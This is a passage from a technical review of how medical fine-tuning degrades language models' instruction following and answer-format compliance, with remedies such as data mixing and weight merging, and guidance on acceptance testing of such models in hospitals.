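The score losses don't match how much longer the models' answers became after training, although longer answers could break length limits. OLMo's answers more than doubled in length and its IFEval score held up, while Gemma's answers grew by only 16% and its score fell by 20 points. The training settings don't explain the pattern either. Gemma had the lowest learning rate (the size of each update), a tenth of the Apertus models' rate. It went through the data twice, as did EuroLLM-22B and OLMo, the two models that kept their scores best.

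Larger size may offer some protection. In both the Apertus and EuroLLM families, the smaller model lost about 11 or 12 points more than the larger one. The pattern is weak, because there are only two pairs and the training settings differed within each.

The team also removed parts of the training data in turn to see what each contributed, but reports only medical results for these versions. An IFEval score for each would help show whether the exam questions weakened instruction following.

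A model can gain medical ability without losing much of its instruction following. MedGemma-27B, which Google built on the same Gemma model, scored 73.4% on IFEval, only 1.3 points below the original, and gained 7.3 points on the medical exams. The EPFL version of Gemma gained 0.6 points on the exams and lost 20 on IFEval. Google hasn't disclosed MedGemma's training data or full recipe, so it isn't clear what preserved its instruction following.

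Tests of clinical quality would have missed most of the problem. All six models improved on HealthBench, where a language model grades answers against criteria written by physicians, although adjusting for length removed about half of the gain for most of them. In a separate test on 516 clinical cases, Apertus-70B's answers after the medical training had a win rate of 89.7% against its earlier ones, as judged by a majority of three language models, even though it had lost 20.5 points on IFEval. Judges can prefer longer, more complete answers when the prompt doesn't specify a length or format, but a hospital that asks for a two-line summary needs the model to keep to two lines.

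HealthBench scores did show some warning signs. Among its groups of criteria, scores for communication quality fell in four of the six models and scores for instruction following fell in two.

### When a higher score comes from the parser

The same medical training that lowered IFEval scores raised some scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The test's answer parser accepts only the phrase "the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. Before the training, EuroLLM-22B gave 40.7% of its answers in some other form, even though each prompt contained five solved examples. Afterwards, that share was 2.0%, and the model's score had risen by 16.2 points.

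Dividing each score by the share of readable answers gives the accuracy among those answers, in the last column. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Unreadable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 34.2 → 34.5 | 11.9 → 10.1 | 38.8 → 38.4 |
| Apertus-70B | 43.2 → 41.1 | 13.8 → 5.3 | 50.1 → 43.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.3 → 62.9 | 1.5 → 3.8 | 66.3 → 65.4 |
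| EuroLLM-9B | 27.6 → 31.1 | 23.3 → 11.8 | 36.0 → 35.3 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 31.8 → 48.0 | 40.7 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 49.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 41.8 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 3.9 | 44.4 → 46.9 |

After the training, EuroLLM-22B got a smaller share of its readable answers right than before. This doesn't prove that it knew less, because the answers that became readable may belong to harder questions. But the drop supports the team's conclusion that the higher MMLU-Pro scores come mostly from answer format and are not evidence of better general knowledge. Of the six models, only OLMo got a larger share of its readable answers right.

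A strict parser can also overstate or understate the benefit of medical training. As described earlier, OLMo's gain on the medical exams shrank from 4.92 points under the strict parser to 1.66 under a lenient one. EuroLLM-9B's medical score fell by 0.15 points under the strict parser but rose by 1.70 under the lenient one, because the training had made more of its answers unreadable to the strict parser, including 7.8% on PubMedQA. The two Apertus models' gains were nearly the same under both parsers.

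### What the errors look like

Harmon and colleagues examined nearly 30 cases of later training, mostly for code, mathematics and reasoning. For each test question, they checked whether the model was right before ($a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1$) and wrong afterwards ($a_i^{\text{post}} = 0$). Forgetting is the share of the $N$ questions that changed in this way:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1 \text{ and } a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}$$

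$F$ includes losses that don't show up in average accuracy. If a model forgets the answers to ten questions and learns the answers to ten others, its accuracy stays the same, but $F$ still reflects the ten it forgot.

Some changes are only luck, because a model may guess right the first time and wrong the second. With $k$ options and average accuracies $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$, the researchers estimate the share due to chance and subtract it from $F$:

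$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})$$

For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this gives $0.2/3 \times 0.3 = 0.02$. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, 8% remain after the correction. (The paper works through the same case and arrives at about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.)

Even the corrected figure can't tell lost knowledge from an answer in the wrong form, so the researchers also read individual responses. They found several kinds of failure:

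- A coding model asked who was the president of the US might give a reply and then add program code, often with more answers inside it. A parser can't tell which answer the model means.
- OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on programming problems, wouldn't answer with a letter when the options were numbers. If option (B) is 12, such a model writes "12", and a parser that looks for a letter marks it wrong.
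- Nemotron models trained to reason about code often put their answers inside Python code.
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct paid little attention to the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

Harmon and colleagues caution that the forgetting measured in code-reasoning models depends heavily on how the software extracts answers. They suspect that OpenCodeReasoner's high forgetting comes mainly from weaker instruction following, and they point to its narrow training data. OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broader mix of subjects, forgot less.

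The first of these failures is weaker evidence that later training undoes instruction tuning, because Qwen2.5-Coder, the coding model in that part of the study, started from a base model and had little instruction following to lose. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the problem, which is consistent with the model still being able to find the answer but having mainly become worse at presenting it.

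### MedIF-Bench, a medical test of format

IFEval's prompts are not medical, so a model could do badly on them and still follow the instructions a clinic would give. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedIF-Bench to test this. Its tasks include predicting how a patient's illness will develop and writing a structured report. A text-search pattern checks each response, and the score is the percentage of responses in the prescribed format, whether or not their medical content is correct.

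| Model | Kind of model | MedIF-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| ClinFusion-32B | Medical | 98.9 |
| ClinFusion-8B | Medical | 98.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 86.5 |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 82.6 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 80.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical | 27.4 |

The most direct comparison is between each medical model and the general model it was built on. Yuan and colleagues report that the general models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, follow instructions well. They also report that Lingshu, built on Qwen2.5-VL, lost much of this ability during medical training, while ClinFusion, built on Qwen3-VL, kept nearly all of it. ClinFusion's high score therefore mostly reflects a skill it inherited from Qwen3-VL.

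The same team built the test and the model that scores highest on it. The scores may still be accurate, but the team may have trained the model on formats similar to those it chose for the test, even unintentionally. An IFEval score for ClinFusion would be a useful check, because ClinFusion's developers wrote neither IFEval's prompts nor its scoring rules.

MedGemma 1.5 4B had by far the lowest of these scores. Yuan and colleagues read its responses and found that it consistently failed to use the prescribed formats. They argue that this also made its scores on other tests artificially low, such as 18.7 on PMC-VQA, a test of questions about medical images, and 2.25 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Random guessing would do better on both, so these scores can't measure knowledge alone. The researchers conclude that varied medical data isn't enough unless the training method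 also teaches a model to follow instructions.

That conclusion is reasonable, but one model's score is weak evidence for it. The team ran open models through a single evaluation kit, and a model can fail every format if the software uses the wrong template or cuts its output short. The failure also doesn't seem typical of MedGemma models. In the EPFL team's tests, only 0.7% of the medical exam answers from the larger and older MedGemma-27B were unreadable, and the model nearly matched the original Gemma on IFEval.

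### Adding general examples

One way to protect instruction following is to keep practising it during the medical training. Developers can mix general requests and responses into the medical data, as Cheng and colleagues did for AdaptLLM. If general examples make up a share $\lambda$ of the training, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}.$$

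An update that makes the model ignore word limits now raises the second term if some of the general examples contain word limits. The variety of these examples therefore matters as well as their number. A thousand examples that all ask for a paragraph would do little to keep the model able to follow a request for three bullet points.

Developers of open models often don't have the data used in the original tuning. Instead, they can have the tuned model answer a set of general requests before the medical training, then use its responses as training examples. The review by Harmon and colleagues cites a study in which rehearsal with such synthetic examples reduced forgetting.

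Mixing in general text can also help during continued pretraining. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that it preserves a model's existing abilities. They also mention SaulLM-7B, whose developers added a small amount of general data to their legal corpus. But general text, such as plain web pages, can preserve grammar and common knowledge without giving the model any practice in following instructions.

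All four training datasets in *MeditronFO* are medical, so its results aren't evidence against mixing in general instructions. The obvious next step is to repeat the training with a modest share of those instructions and compare the IFEval scores.

### Changing the teacher

The EPFL team tested a different remedy by having a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the same medical questions and training both sizes of Apertus on its responses instead. All figures are percentages, and the exam column is the average of the four medical exams.

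| Model | Teacher | IFEval | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | None (original model) | 70.1 | 46.5 |
| Apertus-8B | gpt-oss-120b | 38.6 | 49.8 |
| Apertus-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Apertus-70B | None (original model) | 63.4 | 50.6 |
| Apertus-70B | gpt-oss-120b | 42.9 | 55.9 |
| Apertus-70B | Qwen3.8-27B | 49.7 | 54.0 |

Changing the teacher from gpt-oss-120b to Qwen3.8 recovered about a third of the IFEval loss at both model sizes. The team repeated the larger model's training with each teacher and got nearly the same IFEval scores as before, 41.4% with gpt-oss-120b and 49.4% with Qwen3.8, so the advantage wasn't limited to one run. The questions were almost identical, so the difference must come mainly from how the teachers write. Length is an unlikely reason, since Qwen3.8's responses were longer but did less harm.

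The remedy did not lower the smaller model's medical exam scores, but the larger model scored 1.9 points lower than it had with the first teacher, mostly because of PubMedQA. The team recommends gpt-oss-120b when medical test scores are the priority and Qwen3.8 when instruction following matters more. Most of the loss in instruction following remains with either one, which suggests that the narrow range of questions also contributes.

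### Merging with the original model

Weight merging combines the parameters of two related models. To restore instruction following, developers merge the medically trained model with the instruction-tuned model it came from. The simplest method is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{medical}}$$

If the medical training changed the weights by $\Delta$, the average equals $\theta_{\text{original}} + t\Delta$. With $t = 0.5$, merging keeps half of every change. Merging needs no training data and almost no computing time. Ideally, half of the change is enough to keep the medical gains but too little to disturb the older behaviour.

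Many medical developers use spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), a method that Ken Shoemake described in 1985 for animating rotations. It moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{medical}}, \qquad \cos\Omega = \frac{\theta_{\text{original}}\cdot\theta_{\text{medical}}}{\lVert\theta_{\text{original}}\rVert\,\lVert\theta_{\text{medical}}\rVert}$$

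Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. At a right angle, a plain average of two sets of equal length would be 29% shorter than either original, and SLERP corrects for this by multiplying each set by 0.707 instead of 0.5. At small angles, the correction almost disappears. Tanwar and colleagues found a cosine above 0.997 between base and tuned weights, an angle of less than 4.5 degrees. At 4.5 degrees, SLERP multiplies each set by 0.5004. Unless continued pretraining turns the weights much further, SLERP and a plain average should produce nearly the same model.

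The choice of $t$ probably matters more. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues varied it from layer to layer in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). In the first layers, they took the attention weights from the original model and the feed-forward weights from the medical one. In the last layers they did the opposite, and in between they mixed the two models' weights. They took this schedule from earlier work on materials science and used it for every model.

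Researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 7.3 million German medical documents and merged each trained model with its original version. GPT-4.1-mini compared the models' answers to medical questions. The merged version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 66% of comparisons against the original and lost 33%. Its win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters rose from 9% to 31%. But the merged version of that 24-billion-parameter model did worse than its original.

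The paper states that merging restored instruction following, but it doesn't measure this directly. The researchers expected the unmerged models to follow instructions poorly, so they left them out of the comparison of written answers. The multiple-choice tests included the unmerged models, and merging changed the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter models by less than half a point. The results show that continued pretraining and merging together can improve a model's answers, but they don't show how much instruction following continued pretraining removed or merging restored.

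Merging had a serious side effect on Mistral-7B. In a separate check of 216 answers from each model, GPT-4.1 flagged mixed languages in 207 answers from the merged model, compared with 12 from the original. The merged model still clearly won when GPT-4.1-mini compared the two, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The merged Qwen model didn't mix languages in this way, although both merged 7-billion-parameter models became wordier.

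### Before and after merging

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the follow-up by Doll and colleagues, gives better evidence on merging because it also reports some scores for the unmerged models. The team trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on the same German corpus and tested them on five general benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is probably the most informative because the model has to write out an answer. The other four have fixed options, which this kind of test software normally scores by probability. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

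| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Continued pretraining lowered the score in seven of the eight models. Merging then raised it in all eight, and six merged models scored higher than their originals. The contrast between kinds of test was clearest in Qwen3 4B, which lost 13 points on GSM8K after continued pretraining but improved on all four tests with fixed options. That would be expected if the training had mainly damaged the model's ability to write an answer in the required form, but a loss of mathematical skill could produce the same pattern.

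Some of the gains are too large to come from better arithmetic. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 48.0% to 62.8%, and medical web pages are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. More likely, the German text changed how the model wrote its answers, and the parser could read more of them. If so, answer format affects both gains and losses on GSM8K, and an IFEval score for each version would measure instruction following more directly.

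The study also found that style changes faster than knowledge. The researchers saved 18 versions of each model during training, merged each with its original and had GPT-5-mini compare the answers with the original's. Preference scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exams took 3.5 billion. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. Only two of the eight merged models scored higher than their originals on a small German version of HealthBench, so a merged model can sound more like a doctor without giving better medical answers.

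Harmon and colleagues had less success with merging. They merged three models with the earlier versions they were trained from, using both plain averages and SLERP. Even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and lowered it severely for OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but lost some of its previous knowledge. The researchers suggest that later training may have moved the weights too far apart, or that merging works better with more than two models.

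The researchers merged Qwen2.5-Coder with the Qwen2.5 base model. Neither had received instruction tuning, so the merged model should not be expected to follow instructions better. Merging can bring back only an ability that one of the models already has, so a developer who wants to restore instruction following this way needs to keep a copy of the instruction-tuned version.

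## What should be checked before such a model is used in healthcare?

Before a hospital relies on a model, it should test the complete system on its own records. It should count separately the answers that the software rejects, those it misreads, and those that are well-formed but wrong. Instruction tuning mainly reduces rejected and misread answers, and instruction-tuned models still fail often enough to matter. Even a system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about 20 times a day if it handles 2,000 requests daily.

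### One request through a clinical system

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to label its records with diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A discharge note describes a woman who fell at home and broke her T12 vertebra, the lowest in the thoracic spine. The correct code is S22.0, fracture of a thoracic vertebra.

1. The software puts the note into a prompt that ends "Reply with the ICD-10 code only" and adds the model's chat template.
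2. The model writes a response.
3. An answer parser takes the first capital letter followed by two digits, along with any decimal.
4. The software checks that this code exists in ICD-10 and writes it into the record.

| Response | What the software does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "She needs pain relief and physiotherapy." | Finds no code and sends the note to a clerk | Rejected; the clerk loses a few minutes |
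| "The T12 fracture has the code S22.0." | Records T12, the code for a leg fracture at an unspecified level | Misread; the record shows a broken leg |
| "S32.0" | Records S32.0, fracture of a lumbar vertebra | Wrong; the record shows the wrong part of the spine |

The model gave the right code in the misread response. The check in step 4 didn't catch the error, because T12 is both the name of a vertebra and a genuine code. The hospital could prevent this error with a stricter parser that accepts only a code with no other text. The software would then reject the response, and a clerk would enter the code by hand. Strict parsing makes hidden errors visible, but it creates more work.

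Instruction tuning makes a strict parser practical. The parser would send nearly every note to the clerk if a base model seldom replied with a bare code, but far fewer if the model were tuned. Learning to reply with a bare code doesn't teach a model which part of the spine T12 belongs to. Training on notes paired with their codes might, but a tuned model can still give consistently wrong answers in the correct format, as Gemma 2 did when it named the same unsuitable drug in response to all five wordings.

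Errors can also arise after parsing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) lists unsafe orders among the risks when software wrongly maps a model's JSON to HL7 or FHIR, two standards for exchanging health records. For example, a program might store a suspected diagnosis in the field for confirmed ones. Better instruction following can't fix such mapping errors, so a test has to trace each answer into the record.

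### Format errors in 2,400 hospital cases

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). The model received the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans in a fixed format until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

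Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM, three general instruction-tuned models with 70 billion parameters each, completed the task. They made a format error every two to four patients when requesting the next step, and requested a tool that didn't exist every two to five patients. When giving the diagnosis, they made an error every three to five patients. In a simpler version that supplied all the information at once, WizardLM followed the format very consistently, but Llama 2 Chat made an error on almost every patient. A model's format errors on one task are therefore a poor guide to its format errors on another.

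When a model wrote "Perform a physical examination" instead of "Action: Physical Examination", the software counted the error but still supplied the requested results. The accuracy figures therefore leave out some of the harm that format errors would cause in a system without such repairs. Even so, when the models had to gather the information themselves, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM.

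Many answers were wrong for reasons unrelated to format. In a separate test, the model had to label a laboratory result as low, normal or high, given the normal range in the prompt. Llama 2 Chat labelled only 26.5% of the low results correctly. A format check would not catch an answer of "normal" for a dangerously low potassium level.

The researchers also tested two medical models, Meditron-70B and Clinical Camel, but only on the simpler version of the task. They left both out of the full task because, they explain, models without instruction tuning couldn't complete it. That description fits Meditron better than Clinical Camel, whose developers trained it partly on conversations. If Clinical Camel also failed, training on conversations isn't enough to prepare a model for a long task with a strict format.

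### What has changed since 2024

All five of those models derive from Llama 2, released in 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's leading models. Data rules also kept the researchers from sending patient records to commercial services such as GPT-4. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026) reports near human-level agreement when GPT-5.2 labelled 100 clinical notes in a fixed JSON format. The format is much easier to follow in that task, because the model labels each note in one step from a set list instead of managing a long series of requests.

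Recent models that a hospital can run itself have a more mixed record. Bi and colleagues published compliance rates in November 2026 as part of OpenMedEval. The compliance rate is the share of responses that contain only the chosen option letter. The last column shows each rate applied to 2,000 requests a day.

| Group of models | Compliance | Other responses per day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 family | 99.2% | 16 |
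| QWQ and Phi4-Reasoning | 98.7% | 26 |
| ExaOne-Deep and Magistral | 97.4% | 52 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 | 96.1% | 78 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 94.7% | 106 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 93.2% | 136 |
| Gemma and Gemma 2 | 91.8% | 164 |
| Models under 3 billion parameters | 87.3% | 254 |

The paper doesn't explain how it averaged these rates. Every model answered every question, so pooling all responses in a group would give the same figure as averaging the models' individual rates, but weighting the 93 datasets equally could change it. The groups probably also overlap, since the Qwen group includes models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which would count as small models too.

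A hospital needs the compliance rate of the specific model it installs, because a family's average can also hide a poor model. If six models in a family of seven complied 99.9% of the time and the seventh complied only 95.0% of the time, the average would still be 99.2%.

The 99.2% figure for DeepSeek-R1 needs care because Bi and colleagues describe the required response in one place as the letter alone and in another as reasoning followed by a letter. DeepSeek-R1 models normally write out long reasoning, so the figure was probably measured after software had removed it. A hospital whose software doesn't do this could see a far lower rate. All prompts contained five solved examples, and 99.9% of the questions were in Chinese, so the rates may not apply to short English prompts without examples.

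A model can reply in the right form and still misinterpret the question. When three language models classified the wrong answers by cause, they attributed 12.4% of the reasoning models' errors to misinterpreting the question, compared with 8.4% for general models. The reasoning models made fewer errors overall, so they didn't necessarily misinterpret more questions.

### Valid JSON that contradicts itself

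*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three recent local models and shows why a low rejection rate can be misleading. The study gave the models six invented acute cases, each in three stages. At every stage, the models had to return JSON with probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care, and name the action they ranked highest. The study used 21 wordings of the prompt and ran everything three times, with the software enforcing the JSON structure.

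The table shows results for the last stage under the ordinary prompt. The final column gives the share of valid responses in which the named action also had the highest probability.

| Model | Invalid responses | Named action matched the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 19.8% | 95.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 26.7% | 98.9% |

A validation step should check that related fields agree, as well as checking the structure, because a response can be valid and still contradict itself. Gemma 3 gave the fewest invalid responses, but in about six out of ten responses it named one action and gave a higher probability to another. Software that read the named action would then recommend a different action from software that read the probabilities. A program can detect this contradiction without knowing the right answer.

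The invalid responses are surprising because the software was supposed to permit only valid output. One possible cause is the 1,000-token limit. If a response reaches the limit before the closing bracket, the JSON is incomplete even if every token in it was permitted. The limit would also help explain why invalid responses from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss became more common as the cases went on, although the study doesn't test this.

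An extra instruction meant to make responses more stable raised gpt-oss's rate of invalid responses at the last stage from 26.7% to 39.9%. For Gemma 3, the same instruction caused no invalid responses and made its probabilities vary less with the wording. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt change that helps one model will help another. Harada measured stability and structure but not whether the recommendations were medically sound, and the six invented cases can't represent a hospital's patients.

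### How clinicians phrase the request

Prompts written by clinicians differ more than the small variations researchers usually test. For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, a team hired 20 medical professionals from several countries to write instructions for 16 tasks based on hospital notes. The team removed eight people whose instructions were poor or incomplete, then tested seven instruction-tuned models, three of them medical, with every instruction from the other 12.

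Ten tasks required a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had diabetes. The researchers scored these with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the same model and task, AUROC differed by up to 0.6 between the best and worst instructions. Since no score can exceed 1, the worst instruction in that case must have scored 0.4 or less, which is worse than guessing. On the six term-extraction tasks, F1 varied by up to 0.4.

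On the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers compared the first-token probabilities of the permitted labels. Every response therefore produced a usable score, so rejected answers can't explain the gap. Some of the variation may come from this scoring method, which can misjudge tuned models. But for extraction, the software read the written output, and the wording still mattered a great deal.

The general models usually did better than the medical models built on them. With the best instruction, Clinical Camel extracted drug names better than any other medical model, but its median score was the lowest. Experience with language models didn't fully explain who wrote good instructions, so a short training course for staff may not solve the problem.

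The wording of instructions also affected how well models predicted deaths in different groups of patients. With some instructions, the AUROC of Asclepius, a medical model, differed by up to 0.35 between White and non-White patients, and by up to 0.19 between men and women. Only 49 of the 160 patients were non-White, and a group that small probably includes few deaths, so chance could account for part of the racial gap. Hospitals should still compare groups, because a change of wording could make the system worse for some patients without changing its average performance.

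Instruction tuning doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive to wording. *POSIX* (2024) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that most tuned versions were less affected by changes to the template of multiple-choice questions. They tended to be more affected by other changes, especially on open-ended requests. The tuned versions had also received preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate instruction tuning. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes language models as extremely sensitive to small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning.

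The safest option is to store one tested prompt in the software and let clinicians supply only the note. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a tutorial on mental health notes, recommends making small changes to the prompt early on and checking both the scores and the individual errors after each change. If staff need to write their own prompts, the test should cover prompts from many of them, including those who write badly.

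### An acceptance test

A hospital can get a useful limit on the failure rate from a run of trials without any failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

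If 300 trials produce no failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, so the hospital can say that the rate is below about 1%, but not that the system never fails.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

How much a failure rate matters depends on the kind of failure. If 1% of 2,000 notes a day are rejected, a clerk could deal with those 20 in about an hour. At 5%, there would be 100, and the system might save little work. Twenty misread codes a day would be much worse, because nobody would know which records to correct, and 7,300 wrong codes would build up in a year.

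The hospital needs separate limits for rejected, misread and wrong answers. Software can count rejected answers, so running thousands of trials takes little effort. A person has to compare each response with what the software recorded to find misread answers. Finding wrong answers requires a clinician's own answer for every note. Few models will get through 300 notes without an error, so the hospital should report the error rate with its margin of error. For example, 30 wrong codes in 300 notes would be an error rate of 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

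The hospital should fix the number of trials in advance. If one trial fails, the hospital can't keep testing until it gets 300 clean trials in a row. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, so claiming a rate below 1% would require about 475 trials. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unreliable system will pass by luck. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If developers try ten such versions, each on a fresh set of notes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. They should use one set of notes to improve the prompt and reserve another for the final test.

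The trials also have to be independent. Five wordings of the same note don't count as five trials, and neither do five runs of one prompt at temperature 0. The notes should be a random sample of those the system will receive, including long, badly scanned and half-finished ones. A test with no failures overall may still leave the failure rate for a small group uncertain. If only 30 of the 300 notes come from the children's ward, the upper bound on the failure rate for that ward is about 10%.

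Published rates can't replace this test, because the prompt and the software can matter as much as the model, as the prompt did for Meditron-7B on MedQA. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the accuracy of Llama models changed notably when researchers added or removed "STs", apparently the template's special tokens. The hospital should test with the exact prompt, template, token limit, numerical precision and parser it plans to use. It should repeat the test whenever one of them changes and after any further medical training, which can remove much of a model's ability to follow instructions.

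### Alternatives to tuning

Constrained decoding is the quickest way to stop a model from writing anything other than a code. In the vertebra example, the software could permit only ICD-10 codes, which would eliminate nearly all rejected and misread answers. The model would then have to give a code even when the note doesn't support one. The software could also permit an answer such as "unclear", but the hospital would have to test whether the model uses it. The study of multiple sclerosis notes gave GPT-5.2 a similar option, a warning field where it could mark uncertainty.

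Output validation with retries checks each response and asks again if it is unusable. If 5% of responses fail and each attempt is independent, a single retry reduces the rate to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, or from 100 failures a day to 5. Retries help less when failures are not independent, and real failures seldom are. Suppose that 4% of notes always fail because they are too long, and the remaining failures are random. A retry then leaves about 80 failures a day. At temperature 0, repeating the same prompt does not help, so the software has to change the prompt or sample at random.

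Retrying also can't fix a model that rarely answers. If 99% of responses are unusable, as with Meditron-7B on PubMedQA, the software would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of one usable answer. It would then accept the first response that happened to contain a permitted word, and the presence of that word is weak evidence that the model answered the question. Validation works best as a safeguard for a model that already follows instructions.

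A general instruction-tuned model with relevant documents in its prompt may be a better choice than a medical model without instruction tuning. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 7,747 questions built from 55 decision trees in US cancer guidelines. Each question describes a patient and asks for the next step. All the medical models did poorly, regardless of size. The researchers suggest that most of them come from older base models that may struggle to follow instructions and reason.

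Putting the relevant decision tree in the prompt raised Meditron-70B's score from 0.230 to 0.462, on a measure that gives more weight to questions with more options. Meditron-7B improved by 86%. Further training on the same decision trees brought only small gains for most models, although Meditron-7B's score nearly doubled. The hospital can also replace a document in the prompt when the guideline changes, without retraining the model.

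Even when given the right guideline, Meditron-70B scored less than half of the possible total, so supplying documents doesn't make up for a model that uses them poorly. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between scores on these questions and on IFEval was 0.71. This fits the idea that following instructions helps with guidelines, but newer models tend to be better at both. The correlation with a test of medical knowledge was higher, at 0.85. In practice, the software also has to find the right document. A small model that Li and colleagues trained for this chose the right guideline 98% of the time, so it would choose the wrong one for about one patient in 50.

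A small classifier is often the simplest solution when the task has a fixed list of answers. It scores each permitted label and produces no text for the software to parse. The Parkinson's study compared language models with conventional classifiers that used the same clinical measurements. Several language models were about as accurate as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but their answers varied with the prompt, while the conventional classifiers always gave the same prediction for the same patient. Fine-tuning made the smaller language models more accurate and more stable, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, correctly classified everyone in a later group of patients.

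The researchers had made little effort to optimise the conventional classifiers, which may have made the language models look better. A classifier needs labelled examples and can perform only the task it was trained for. Many hospitals already have years of notes that staff have coded, so a classifier is a sensible first option for common diagnoses. It would be a poor choice for rare codes with few examples, or for staff who want to ask new questions about a record.

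### What developers and regulators advise

Hernández Cano and colleagues advised against medical use of Meditron without further adaptation and testing, including randomised controlled trials "in real-world practice settings". A randomised trial can show whether patients or staff benefit, but it is expensive, so the acceptance test should come first to check that software can read the model's answers.

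An instruction-tuned model still needs limits on its use. Google's *MedLM model card*, for an earlier commercial medical model, described the model as intended for drafting text for a person to review. It prohibited direct use by patients and use as a medical device, and recommended the model only for answering medical questions and summarising. Writing codes into a record without review would have fallen outside that advice.

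Some general advice in regulators' publications also applies to output format. Slides on the website of the US regulator, the FDA, are not official policy, but they recommend regular checks with locked, up-to-date datasets, "prompt versioning", and controls that reveal fragility when the input varies. A hospital could meet these recommendations by keeping a locked set of notes and repeating the acceptance test after each change to the prompt. The slides also warn that human oversight alone isn't enough, because people tend to rely too much on automated output.

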